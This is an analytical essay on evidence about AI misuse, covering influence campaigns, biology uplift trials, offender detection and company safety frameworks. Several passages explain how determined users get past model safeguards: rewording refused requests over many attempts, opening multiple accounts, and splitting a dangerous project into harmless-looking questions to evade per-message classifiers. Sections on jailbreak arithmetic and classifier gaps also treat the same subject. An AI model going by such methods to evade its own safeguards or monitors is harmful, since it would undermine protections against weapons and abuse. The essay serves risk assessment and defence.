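OpenAI rated these campaigns 4 and 5 on a six-point scale of severity. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that OpenAI had never before reported a campaign it considered high-impact. In the Iranian case, the comments cost almost nothing to produce, but they can't explain much of the rating. There were fewer than a hundred articles, and placing each one in a real publication required an editor to accept it. An earlier Russian campaign, which promoted a self-described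 expert community called the International Burke Institute, reached relatively small audiences, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).

Narayanan and Kapoor expected roughly this from cheaper propaganda. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but considers their effect on public opinion an open question.

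However, changing people's opinions may be the wrong test of propaganda. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) describes how two Clemson University researchers tracked invented stories about the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, as they spread from a Russian social media campaign into Google searches. By this account, Russian campaigns now try to change what people talk about and rarely try to change what they believe. A survey of beliefs would miss that effect, and a count of the likes on each post might miss it too.

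Propagandists are also hard to rank by how much harm they want to do, since many of them work for someone else. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) reports that the Russian operators used ChatGPT to write updates for their superiors. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts, probably run from China, whose operators used ChatGPT to write posts and automate logins to several platforms, and then to polish their work reports. The output of such operators may depend on a government's budget and on what a manager wants to see, and hardly at all on how they feel about the target. If public disapproval persuaded one of them to resign, the employer could hire somebody else.

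Anthropic's 2025 report describes North Koreans who used Claude to get and keep programming jobs at technology companies under false pretences, to earn money for the regime's weapons programmes. Many appeared unable to do basic technical work or write a professional message without it. Such a scheme used to need extensively trained staff, so AI has eased the state's shortage of skilled people, much as it might ease a lone criminal's shortage of time.

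### What people who handle abuse report

Company threat reports mostly cover offenders who interest security teams. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler et al., 2026) gives a wider view, based on six-hour workshops with 43 specialists in "trust and safety", the work of protecting people from abuse online. The specialists came from companies, universities and civil society in Asia, Europe and North America, and worked on child safety, elections, hate and harassment, scams, or violent extremism.

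In all five fields, the specialists said AI helps both attackers and defenders. It lets attackers work faster and on a larger scale, and lets people make convincing propaganda or deepfakes that they could not have made before. Defenders hope to use it to find harmful material, run investigations and spare human moderators some of the worst parts of the job. The specialists expected attackers to gain first and defenders to catch up later, in ways that would differ by field.

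The participants' agreement is some evidence because their experience was so varied, but it is not a measurement. The researchers, most of whom work at Google, invited people already known as experts and asked how AI was affecting their field and how it might affect it later. The workshops therefore can't show how much of the growth comes from a few prolific offenders and how much from newcomers.

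Kelley and colleagues also explain how platforms find known material, and their account suggests that defending against originals is very different from defending against copies. Platforms recognise illegal images and terrorist videos by comparing each upload with a shared list of digital fingerprints. In early 2024 the main list for terrorist material had 2.3 million fingerprints covering about 408,000 images, videos and texts. This works because people mostly share the same files. In 2023 the American clearinghouse for reports of child sexual abuse material received a million reports in one day because of a single viral meme, and coped by using software to group the duplicates.

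This kind of defence can therefore handle many people sharing one file, even though each of them adds to the volume. One person with an image generator could be harder to handle, because a new image has no fingerprint on the list, and a thousand of them could need a thousand separate decisions. The fingerprint system depended on the effort of making new material, which in Mowshowitz's terms was load-bearing friction.

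### Who is missing from the reports

Every offender in these accounts got caught or left evidence behind. AWS could study the firewall attacker closely because that person stored plans, stolen passwords and software on a publicly accessible server. Talos relied on conversation logs that offenders had left unprotected. People who hide their activity well are presumably rarer in both samples than among offenders as a whole.

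If investigators miss some offenders, harm could look either more or less concentrated than it is. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1,000 small offenders have 10 victims each and 10 large offenders have 1,000 each, so the two groups do equal harm. The table shows what investigators would see if large offenders were easier to catch because they are so active, or harder to catch because they are careful.

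| | Everyone | Large offenders easier to catch | Large offenders harder to catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small offenders seen | 1,000 | 50 | 500 |
| Large offenders seen | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Victims of small offenders | 10,000 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Victims of large offenders | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Large offenders' share of the harm | 50% | 95% | 17% |

Nobody outside the companies can tell which of these errors is larger, and the companies may not know either, because each sees only its own service. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home sends no requests to its developer, and Talos watched one offender switch to an uncensored model after a mainstream one refused to help.

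Even a complete list of banned accounts would be an uncertain guide to the number of offenders, because one person can open twenty accounts and a gang can share one. Anthropic's review gives no total for the accounts the company banned that year or for the users it never suspected.

Companies then choose which cases to publish. A dramatic case does more than many routine attempts at petty fraud to warn other defenders, show that the company is vigilant and, less comfortably, advertise how capable its product is. Neves notes that published reports have concentrated on cybercriminals and largely ignored the overlap with extremists, so they are least informative about the people most likely to attempt harm by a single act, such as a mass killing. A company might also have good reason not to publish such a case, since a detailed account could help someone else attempt the same thing.

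Companies could estimate the total number of offenders, including those they haven't detected, with a method ecologists use to estimate animal populations. If one company knew of 100 offenders, another knew of 80, and 20 names appeared on both lists, the total would be about 100 × 80 / 20, or 400. The estimate would be too low if the same careless people tended to appear on both lists, and it would leave out anyone who used neither service. Outsiders can't make this estimate because Anthropic anonymised the data it published on the 832 accounts. The companies could, since they already share some information about offenders privately.

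Even a complete list of offenders would not show how much AI had helped them. The firewall attacker relied on weak passwords and well-known hacking tools that anyone could download. AWS judged that the same campaign would once have needed a larger and more skilled team. That is plausible, but there is no observed attempt by the same person without AI to compare it with.

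## Controlled trials of whether AI makes people more capable

In uplift studies, researchers choose at random who gets an AI system, then compare their results with those of people who don't. Records of misuse lack this comparison. If the groups are large enough, each will have a similar mix of talent and persistence, so a sizeable difference in results probably comes from the AI. Because researchers can't recruit would-be terrorists, they ask volunteers to attempt harmless tasks that require similar skills.

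The first prominent trials, in early 2024, tested only planning. Mouton, Lucas and Guest, at the research organisation RAND, had small teams plan a biological attack on paper. Teams with a language model did not produce significantly better plans than teams with the internet alone. OpenAI gave written tasks to 50 people with biology doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points out of ten for those with doctorates and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. Far stronger models have since replaced the ones tested, so both studies are now mainly of historical interest.

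### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of practical work. Most of the researchers belong to Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology. They recruited 153 people around Boston who had at most two weeks' experience with the relevant techniques. About four-fifths were undergraduates, and half had a background in biological subjects.

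Between late June and late August 2025, the volunteers could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed. All of them first took a four-hour course in using AI and were then randomly assigned to one of two groups. One group of 77 had the internet and the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

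Three of the trial's five tasks, the "core" ones, represented the main stages of making a virus from a known genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio, or the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal.

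Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task.

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

None of these differences was statistically significant among all 153 volunteers. Among the 128 who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with AI succeeded in growing cells, compared with 63% of those without, a significant difference. People with AI also finished the cell task about six days sooner. But Hong and colleagues made many comparisons, which made it more likely that at least one would look significant by chance.

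The researchers also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. Its best estimate was that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after low completion rates had left the planned analyses with little statistical power, so it carries less weight than the main result.

The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. They estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. The results for the 21 steps aren't independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. Still, they suggest that AI helped novices start tasks and make progress, even though it didn't help more of them finish.

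The trial was too small to show much about whether AI helped novices finish. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The actual rates were much lower, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. It is reasonable evidence that mid-2025 models did not greatly improve the average novice's chances, but weak evidence against a doubling of the odds.

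### What forecasters expected

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports predictions that 77 people made before the results came out. The forecasters were 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. They estimated what proportion of each trial group would complete the three core tasks.

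| | Internet only | AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew most about laboratory work, were the least accurate. There were only 17 of them, so this may not mean much, but someone who has done a procedure for years might forget how hard it was to learn.

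The forecasters had also estimated the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion of damage. Laboratory accidents counted as well as attacks. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Parry and colleagues then asked the forecasters about hypothetical results. If a 2026 repeat of the trial found that 25% of people with AI succeeded and 5% of people without it, the median forecaster would put the risk of an outbreak at 0.7%. A fivefold higher success rate in the laboratory would therefore only roughly double the estimated risk. That makes sense if AI has little effect on accidents and attackers face obstacles besides laboratory work. The forecasters did not expect such a result soon. Their median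 forecast was that 7% of the AI group would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat.

### Tests at a computer

Novices gain far more from AI when the work consists of answering questions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts on three of the four sets with expert scores, although the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards.

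Ten people without a scientific background answered the written and multiple-choice questions, which made up six of the eight sets, and 47 people with scientific and programming experience did the rest. The ten alternated between working with and without AI, so differences in their ability can't explain the result, but the sample was still small.

The models often scored higher alone than the novices using them, so some people must have overruled correct answers or asked poor questions. Someone who copied the model's answer might have done better, and a more practised user might do better still.

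A British finding falls between the two trials. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus. The institute also reported that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI. This alone does not show that AI made them more capable, since five of the Boston volunteers completed all the core tasks without AI.

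Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, gave a three-day practical task to ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, none of whom had laboratory experience. Three of the five with AI succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference and the same four people would have succeeded anyway, a random split would put at least three of them in the AI group 26% of the time. After a second attempt, four of the five in the AI group had succeeded. The paper reports three of five for the other group, but the successes it lists add up to two. Staff also helped anyone who got stuck, so these figures overstate what the volunteers could have done alone.

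Romero-Severson and colleagues consider their observations more useful than the totals. In preparatory sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could process video and sound repeatedly produced instructions to press a red button on machines that had no red button. The text-only version that replaced it produced better instructions, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

### Wrong advice or clumsy hands

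Models that beat experts on written tests did little for novices in the lab. A common explanation is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire by doing something and find hard to put into words. Both groups in the Boston trial named YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, which suggests that they needed to see how an expert did the work. By the eighth week, the people with AI thought it was less useful than they had in the second, while the people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

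In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans offered a different explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They and their colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and at RAND compared the volunteers' AI conversations with their laboratory notebooks. They focused on the planning stage of the DNA task, in which each volunteer had to choose the right materials and method, because that stage requires no manual skill.

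Practical skill seems to have been a smaller obstacle than the original analysis suggested. That analysis recorded 60 people in the AI group as requesting materials, 56 of them correctly, but only 12 completed the task. Many of the 56 had also requested several wrong materials. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used wrong materials in their last attempt and another four used the wrong method. Only 29 people had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded.

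If all 60 had started with a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, the AI group's success rate on this task would have been 32% instead of 16%, compared with 18% for the internet group. That estimate is probably too high, because people who choose a workable plan are likely to be better at lab work too. Even so, poor lab technique is unlikely to explain all of the trial's result. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models released in 2026 no longer made the mistakes that had misled the volunteers and handled badly written questions better. The forecasters who expected a success rate of 7% in 2026 did not have this analysis.

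### Trials with experts

AI companies have begun to run uplift trials with trained biologists and report them in system cards, the documents developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview covers two such trials, both of which assessed written plans. In one, biologists wrote a detailed protocol for making a difficult virus that other scientists had already described. According to a wiki article, *Claude Mythos Preview*, biologists who used the model made an average of 4.3 critical errors, those who used its predecessor made about 6.5, and those with only the internet made 11.6.

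That is 63% lower than the internet-only figure, but a protocol with four critical errors still fails. How much the improvement matters depends on whether the person can find and correct the remaining errors. An experienced virologist might be able to, which is one reason to expect trained people to benefit first.

In the other trial, people with biology doctorates tried to devise a scenario for a catastrophe worse than any in the past. Every plan they produced had critical shortcomings, whether or not they used the model, although leading specialists could consistently produce largely feasible plans. Anthropic also asked more than a dozen specialists to probe the model. On a scale from 0 to 4, the median specialist rated its help at 2, which meant it saved meaningful time, and nobody gave it a 4.

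In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in its card for Mythos 5 that the model probably could not provide the help needed to create new kinds of weapon, but that this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

These trials give some evidence about people with training, but outsiders must take much of it on trust. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique of the September 2026 card, agrees with Anthropic's overall conclusion. It objects that the evidence may have come from fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed help with chemical weapons, and that Anthropic disclosed no independent check. With so few experts, one unusually skilled or sceptical person could change the result.

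### What an average hides

All these trials compare averages, which may barely change even when AI has a large effect on a few people. Suppose every volunteer has a 1% chance of success without AI, and AI raises that chance to 5% for the 2% who are exceptionally persistent but does nothing for anyone else. The overall success rate then rises from 1% to 1.08%.

A trial would need about 250,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise. The Boston trial had about 77 in each group, so each would have contained one or two of the persistent people. But if only persistent people would attempt an attack, AI would multiply successful attacks by five. The pooled estimate's upper limit of 2.62 doesn't rule out this fivefold increase, because it applies to the average novice, whose chance of success in the example rises by a factor of only 1.08.

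If a trial recruited only persistent people, about 280 in each group would be enough to detect a rise from 1% to 5%. But finding those 560 people would mean screening 28,000 volunteers, and there is no reliable way to tell in advance who will persist.

The average effect could also be larger than the effect on the most determined people. AI seems to have helped novices get started, which stubborn people may manage without it. If AI mainly helps those who would otherwise give up in the first week, it will raise the average but do little for anyone who was going to spend six months on the problem.

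Hong and colleagues found no sign that AI's effect on the cell task varied with reasoning ability or previous experience of biology or AI, but a trial of this size would probably have missed such differences. Detecting a difference in AI's effect between two halves of the volunteers takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size. Comparing the top 2% with everyone else takes far more. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 proposed guidelines, emphasises having enough participants to detect differences between people. It also recommends treating a single trial as evidence about one combination of people, task and model, which would rule out using the Boston result as an estimate for committed attackers.

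The results suggest that ability was concentrated in a few people. In the internet group, 18% completed the DNA task and 12% the virus task. If success at the two tasks were unrelated, one or two of the 76 people would have completed both, but five did. In the AI group, the expected number was two, and four completed both. These people may have had more talent or persistence, or finished one task early enough to have time for the next.

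### How volunteers differ from committed misusers

The volunteers attended an average of 37 of the 39 sessions, which may make them more reliable than many people with violent plans would be. They received an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the protocol, which could mean either succeeding at the tasks or staying for all eight weeks.

But even someone who attended every session had only 156 hours, and the rules forbade study at home. In Righetti's estimates, the most likely successful attackers would work full time for six months, which is about 1,000 hours.

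More time might make a large difference. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), by scientists at SecureBio, estimates that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and a whole procedure in weeks to months, but that diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. It argues that dangerous work may need mainly the simpler skills, so inexperience is a weaker defence than people assume. On this timetable, the Boston trial ended at about the point when a part-time beginner would be getting competent. A longer trial would probably find more successes in both groups, but it is unclear whether the gap between them would grow.

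A committed misuser also has months to learn to use AI, whereas the volunteers had a four-hour course. Of the volunteers with AI, 40% never uploaded a photograph, though a model can often identify what is wrong with an experiment from one. In an essay for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Righetti, who also helped to run the trial, points out that such trials measure the combination of a model's ability and the participants' ability to use it. If people are slow to learn how to use AI, a trial will understate what they could eventually do with it. A misuser can also use tools that other people build on top of the model.

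However, people who used AI more in the Boston trial were not significantly more likely to succeed at the cell task. This is weak evidence against the value of practice, because people may ask more questions when they are struggling, so heavier use does not necessarily mean greater skill with AI.

The volunteers also had to work alone. They could read online forums but not post on them, and the researchers blocked email and messaging. Someone planning an attack could ask strangers for advice under a false pretext or pay for help. If the volunteers had been able to do that, more people in both groups would probably have succeeded. AI's contribution might have been smaller, because a helpful stranger can provide some of the same advice, or larger, because a novice could use AI to work out which questions to ask.

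In other ways the trial was much easier than a real attempt. The volunteers did not have to buy equipment, obtain materials or hide what they were doing, and they worked on separate tasks that they never had to combine. The models' safety filters were off. Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that anyone who passed could set up a laboratory or carry out a complete project.

Five people succeeded without AI. Taken at face value, that number implies that between about 3% and 14% of similar students could do the core tasks in eight weeks with a good laboratory and the internet. AI could save these people time or prevent mistakes, but they could already do the tasks without it. AI therefore adds less to the danger than the example of the persistent 2% suggests if committed misusers tend to be among the ablest novices, and more if they tend to be people who would have failed without it.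 None of the trials measured how much anyone wanted to do harm, so they can't settle which is closer to the truth.

### Novices or experts

Researchers disagree about which people to study. One reason to study novices is that they greatly outnumber experts. They are also easier to divide into comparable groups. A hundred people with no laboratory experience, split at random, should form two similar halves, which is less likely with a mixture of recent graduates and professors. Righetti adds in the METR essay that the Boston trial has settled a long argument about what novices can do without AI, so a gain of, say, 15 percentage points in a later trial would be easier to interpret.

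Those who prefer to study experts argue that experts benefit first. An expert knows what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, so a model good enough to guide a beginner through a difficult procedure will already have been helping trained people for some time. If governments and companies wait for novices to succeed in a trial, they may act years too late. Some past attackers and suspects, including Bruce Ivins and members of Aum Shinrikyo, also had training.

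The argument about timing is a good reason to run expert trials, but their results would be harder to interpret than those of novice trials. If AI saves a virologist a month of reading, it is unclear how much more dangerous the virologist becomes, since one who wanted to attack could have spent the month. A novice who gets past a barrier that used to stop all novices adds to the number of people able to attack. Novice trials are therefore better evidence of how many people could do harm, and expert trials of how quickly and ambitiously trained people could do it.

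People between novices and experts may deserve more attention than either group. Someone with a science degree and a few months of practice can spot some errors but still gets stuck on problems a model could help with. In Righetti's AI scenario, science and engineering graduates account for most of the risk. Researchers could also recruit large numbers of them, which they couldn't do with senior virologists.

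### Proposed designs

A crossover trial can account for differences between experts by comparing each expert's performance on one task with AI to their own performance on a similar task without it. Half the participants start with AI and half without, so that the order does not bias the result.

A crossover trial can need far fewer people than a trial with two separate groups. Suppose the time experts need for a task has a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 25 hours, and AI saves ten hours on average. A trial with two separate groups would need about 200 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the saving. If the amount saved varies from person to person with a standard deviation of ten hours, a crossover trial would need about ten people.

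Crossover trials, in which each person does one task with AI and another without it, have two weaknesses. The two tasks must be equally hard, and people who use the AI first can carry what they learned into the second task. The design suits short tasks better than an eight-week project. The ten non-scientists in Zhang and colleagues' study alternated in much the same way, but they were answering questions, not working on a long project.

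Larger bonuses for success might bring volunteers' motivation closer to a committed misuser's. Volunteers would probably study harder and give up later, though they would still stop once the bonus no longer seemed worth the effort. Researchers could randomize the size of the bonus. If AI helped people with a large bonus much more than people with a small one, that would be direct evidence that uplift grows with motivation. Trials could also let both groups use email, forums and paid advice. This would make conditions more realistic while keeping AI the only difference between the groups.

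Researchers agree less about statistics. Romero-Severson and colleagues think people differ too much for conventional significance tests to make sense in such studies. They would break a procedure into stages that people can attempt even after failing the previous one, and record in detail how each person used the AI. By contrast, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* proposes a much stricter significance threshold for new findings, a P value below 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. A trial would then need about 70% more people to have the same chance of detecting an effect.

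A large trial with a strict threshold measures an average better, but detailed records are more useful for studying the few people who do unusually well. Rodriguez and colleagues learned why many volunteers failed by reading records of what the volunteers asked and did. The same records could show how the four people who completed the core tasks with AI used it, and whether they noticed errors that misled others.

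Any single trial also goes out of date quickly. Companies released four new frontier models during the eight weeks in Boston. In the METR essay, Righetti proposes running a trial about every six months, with cheaper automated tests in between, partly so that companies and governments can check whether the automated tests still predict what people can do. The Boston trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year. Righetti considers a shortage of skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money, and says that most costs are fixed, so adding another model to a trial is fairly cheap.

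Repeated trials would show whether the average novice is getting more capable, but they would show much less about the most persistent novices. Two trials a year with 150 people each would involve 1,500 people over five years. Only about 30 of them would belong to the most persistent 2%, and they would have used many different models.

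## How misuse evaluations treat the determined user

Trials rarely include enough of the most persistent people to study them, but companies can also test the model itself by sending it harmful requests and counting refusals. If a model refuses 999 of 1,000 requests, each sent once, its 99.9% refusal rate describes a casual misuser's experience quite well, because that person asks once and gives up. A committed misuser rewords the request and tries again, so the chance that at least one attempt succeeds matters more.

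### One attempt and a thousand

If a safeguard fails once in every 1,000 attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance of getting past it at least once in n attempts is 1 − 0.999^n. That is 0.1% for one attempt and 63% for 1,000. If the company closes the account after 20 attempts, the chance is 2%.

| How often the safeguard fails | 1 attempt | 20 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
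| Once in 100 | 1% | 18% | 99.996% |
| Once in 1,000 | 0.1% | 2% | 63% |
| Once in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.2% | 10% |

Against someone willing to make 1,000 attempts, closing the account after 20 attempts helps more than making the safeguard ten times as reliable. But a person who can open 50 accounts can still make 1,000 attempts, so the limit works only if new accounts are hard to get.

Researchers have repeatedly published ways past leading models' safeguards, and after one such result Anthropic added a filter that stops the method "in over 99% of cases", according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). If the filter failed 1% of the time, someone who made a hundred independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

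Real attempts are not independent. Sending nearly the same request twice often brings the same refusal, so a thousand attempts may be equivalent to far fewer independent ones. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a safeguard has a flaw that lets 1% of attempts through, and a 90% chance that it has no flaw. The average failure rate is still 0.1%, but the chance of getting through in 1,000 attempts is about 10%, compared with 63% if the attempts were independent. People also learn from refusals, which raises their chance of success. If learning raised the average success rate to 0.3%, the chance over 1,000 otherwise independent attempts would be 95%.

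A malicious user may need more than one answer. If each attempt has a one-in-1,000 chance of success, getting 30 separate answers would take about 30,000 attempts. Someone who found a dependable way past the safeguard could get them in about 30 and tell others how to do it. A test that sends each request only once can't distinguish a lucky success from a dependable method.

When harm depends on volume, the average refusal rate is more informative because it affects the cost of each item. If a request for a fake nude costs one cent and succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, each image costs $10 on average. That would deter many buyers, particularly since nudification websites charge much less. Because buyers can use those websites instead, one company's refusals may do little to reduce the total number of fake nudes.

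### Possible, effective and observed

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) describes three stages of evidence about whether people will misuse an AI system. Plausibility is whether the system can do the harmful thing even once. Performance is how well it does it, including how reliably, how cheaply and how much better than other methods. Observed use is whether people actually use it that way.

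Testers usually establish whether a misuse is plausible by red-teaming, which means acting as an attacker. They can do this before a company releases a model, but it is hard to know when they have done enough. Different wording, extra tools or permission to retry may reveal an ability that earlier tests missed. Goldstein and Sastry warn that a company that tests on a small scale may feel safe until the public discovers the misuse. If a weakness shows up once in 100,000 attempts, testers who make 10,000 attempts have about a 10% chance of finding it. A million attempts by the public would almost certainly find it.

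Uplift trials provide evidence of performance, and companies' records of banned accounts provide evidence of observed use. For spam or fraud, a company can release a model, watch what people do with it and correct its mistakes. That approach doesn't work for pandemics, because the first use the company observes could start one.

Goldstein and Sastry also point out that the likelihood of misuse depends on both the system and the attackers' skills, resources and intentions. Testing a model can't reveal any of these facts about the attackers, so evaluators have to assume a particular kind of attacker.

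### The attackers companies plan for

The largest AI companies state these assumptions in their safety frameworks, which list the model abilities that would require stronger safeguards. The table compares the biological and chemical thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who might make a known type of weapon | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | A "novice" with a basic relevant technical background |
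| What the company then requires | Classifiers, access controls, attack testing and tighter security | Safeguards against misuse before release, and tighter security |
| Who might make a new type of weapon | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | An expert, or a model connected to equipment and working without human help |
| What the company then requires | Protections at least as strong, covering more uses, and advice to policymakers | A halt to development until it has specified adequate safeguards |

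The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework focuses on attackers with low to medium resources. It relies on tests that should raise an alert before a model reaches a dangerous level of ability.

All three frameworks require stronger safeguards when a model is found to have certain capabilities, without waiting for an attack. A model meets OpenAI's lower threshold if it provides meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 could. For new weapons, Anthropic considers whether a model could replace one of the few hundred specialists a team would otherwise have to recruit.

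For known weapons, Anthropic and OpenAI both plan for an attacker like the science graduates who pose most of the risk in Righetti's AI scenario. But their definitions cover skill and money, not persistence, so they don't distinguish a graduate who would give up after a weekend from one who would work for six months. Righetti estimated that the second kind accounts for most of the chance of success. An evaluator could correct this by specifying how many attempts, months and user accounts the attacker has.

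Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry call for safeguards that are hard to get past "reliably, sustainably". For new weapons, even well-funded teams should be unlikely to get past them this way. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet these recommendations unilaterally, because the overall risk depends on several developers and the least careful could set the pace of development. For models that could automate the work of large research teams, the recommendations also cover governments and malicious employees, including the company's chief executive.

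OpenAI's thresholds for cyberattacks are based on what a model can do and don't consider who is using it. A model reaches the higher threshold, "Critical", if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach that level. If a model can do all the work, the user's skill matters much less, and the user's intentions and access to the model matter more. The claim that the most malicious user is the one that matters should hold best in that case.

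These frameworks deal mainly with catastrophes. OpenAI's covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm from one person making 5,000 fake nudes falls far below that, so other policies have to deal with most harm by volume. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was already rewriting its framework in August because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds.

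### Classifiers and closed accounts

Training a model to refuse is not enough to stop a determined person, so companies add classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect dangerous requests and answers. In October 2024 Anthropic described a plan with four layers. Access controls would adapt the safeguards to the type of user, and classifiers would check requests and answers in real time. A slower review would look for anything the classifiers had missed, and a rapid-response team would fix newly discovered weaknesses.

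The slower review could use a cheap model to scan every conversation and a more capable one to examine any that looked suspicious. If the cheap model cost a tenth as much to run and flagged 1% of conversations, the review would cost 11% as much as running the capable model on all of them.

Real-time classifiers are a noticeable expense. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version that added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. Amodei later put the cost at close to 5% of the total for running some of Anthropic's models. The classifiers are there to stop very few people, but they add to the expense of serving every customer, and a competitor that leaves them out can charge less.

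A good test of a classifier needs attackers who adapt. Anthropic pays outsiders who find ways past its safeguards, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes an automated system meant to match or outdo hundreds of them combined. Anthropic compared the system's findings with the outsiders' attacks on its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September, and said in October that it had met the goal.

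This imitates a committed misuser much better than a fixed list of prompts does. But doing better than the outsiders doesn't show how many weaknesses both missed. The overlap between their findings could give a rough estimate, as with the two companies' lists of offenders, but it would probably be too low because both are likely to find the easy weaknesses.

A committed misuser looks for the least protected way to reach a model, so an evaluation has to cover every way of reaching it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. The contractors were presumably a far smaller group than the public, which limits how many people could have exploited the gap, but testing the public product would not have revealed it.

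A classifier that judges messages one at a time can also miss a dangerous project that someone has split into harmless-looking questions. Monitoring the whole account makes such projects easier to detect and lets the provider cut off a user after repeated attempts. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports a September 2026 case in which Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported biological weapons development. The case shows that enforcement can reach trained people as well as novices, but it doesn't establish what the scientists intended.

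### Proving who you are

Some companies let people use more of a model's abilities once they have shown who they are and why they need the extra access. OpenAI requires applicants to its trusted-access programme for biology to have a verifiable identity and affiliation, and a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. Anthropic (2026) offers verified security professionals three levels of access, though not on its free plan, and has a similar programme for life scientists.

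These programmes can let companies keep strict safeguards for the public while reducing the burden on known professionals. Identity checks also slow down repeated attempts, because someone who loses a verified account can't quickly replace it. The checks are much less useful against someone with a legitimate laboratory job. Bruce Ivins, whom investigators suspected of the anthrax attacks, would probably have passed them.

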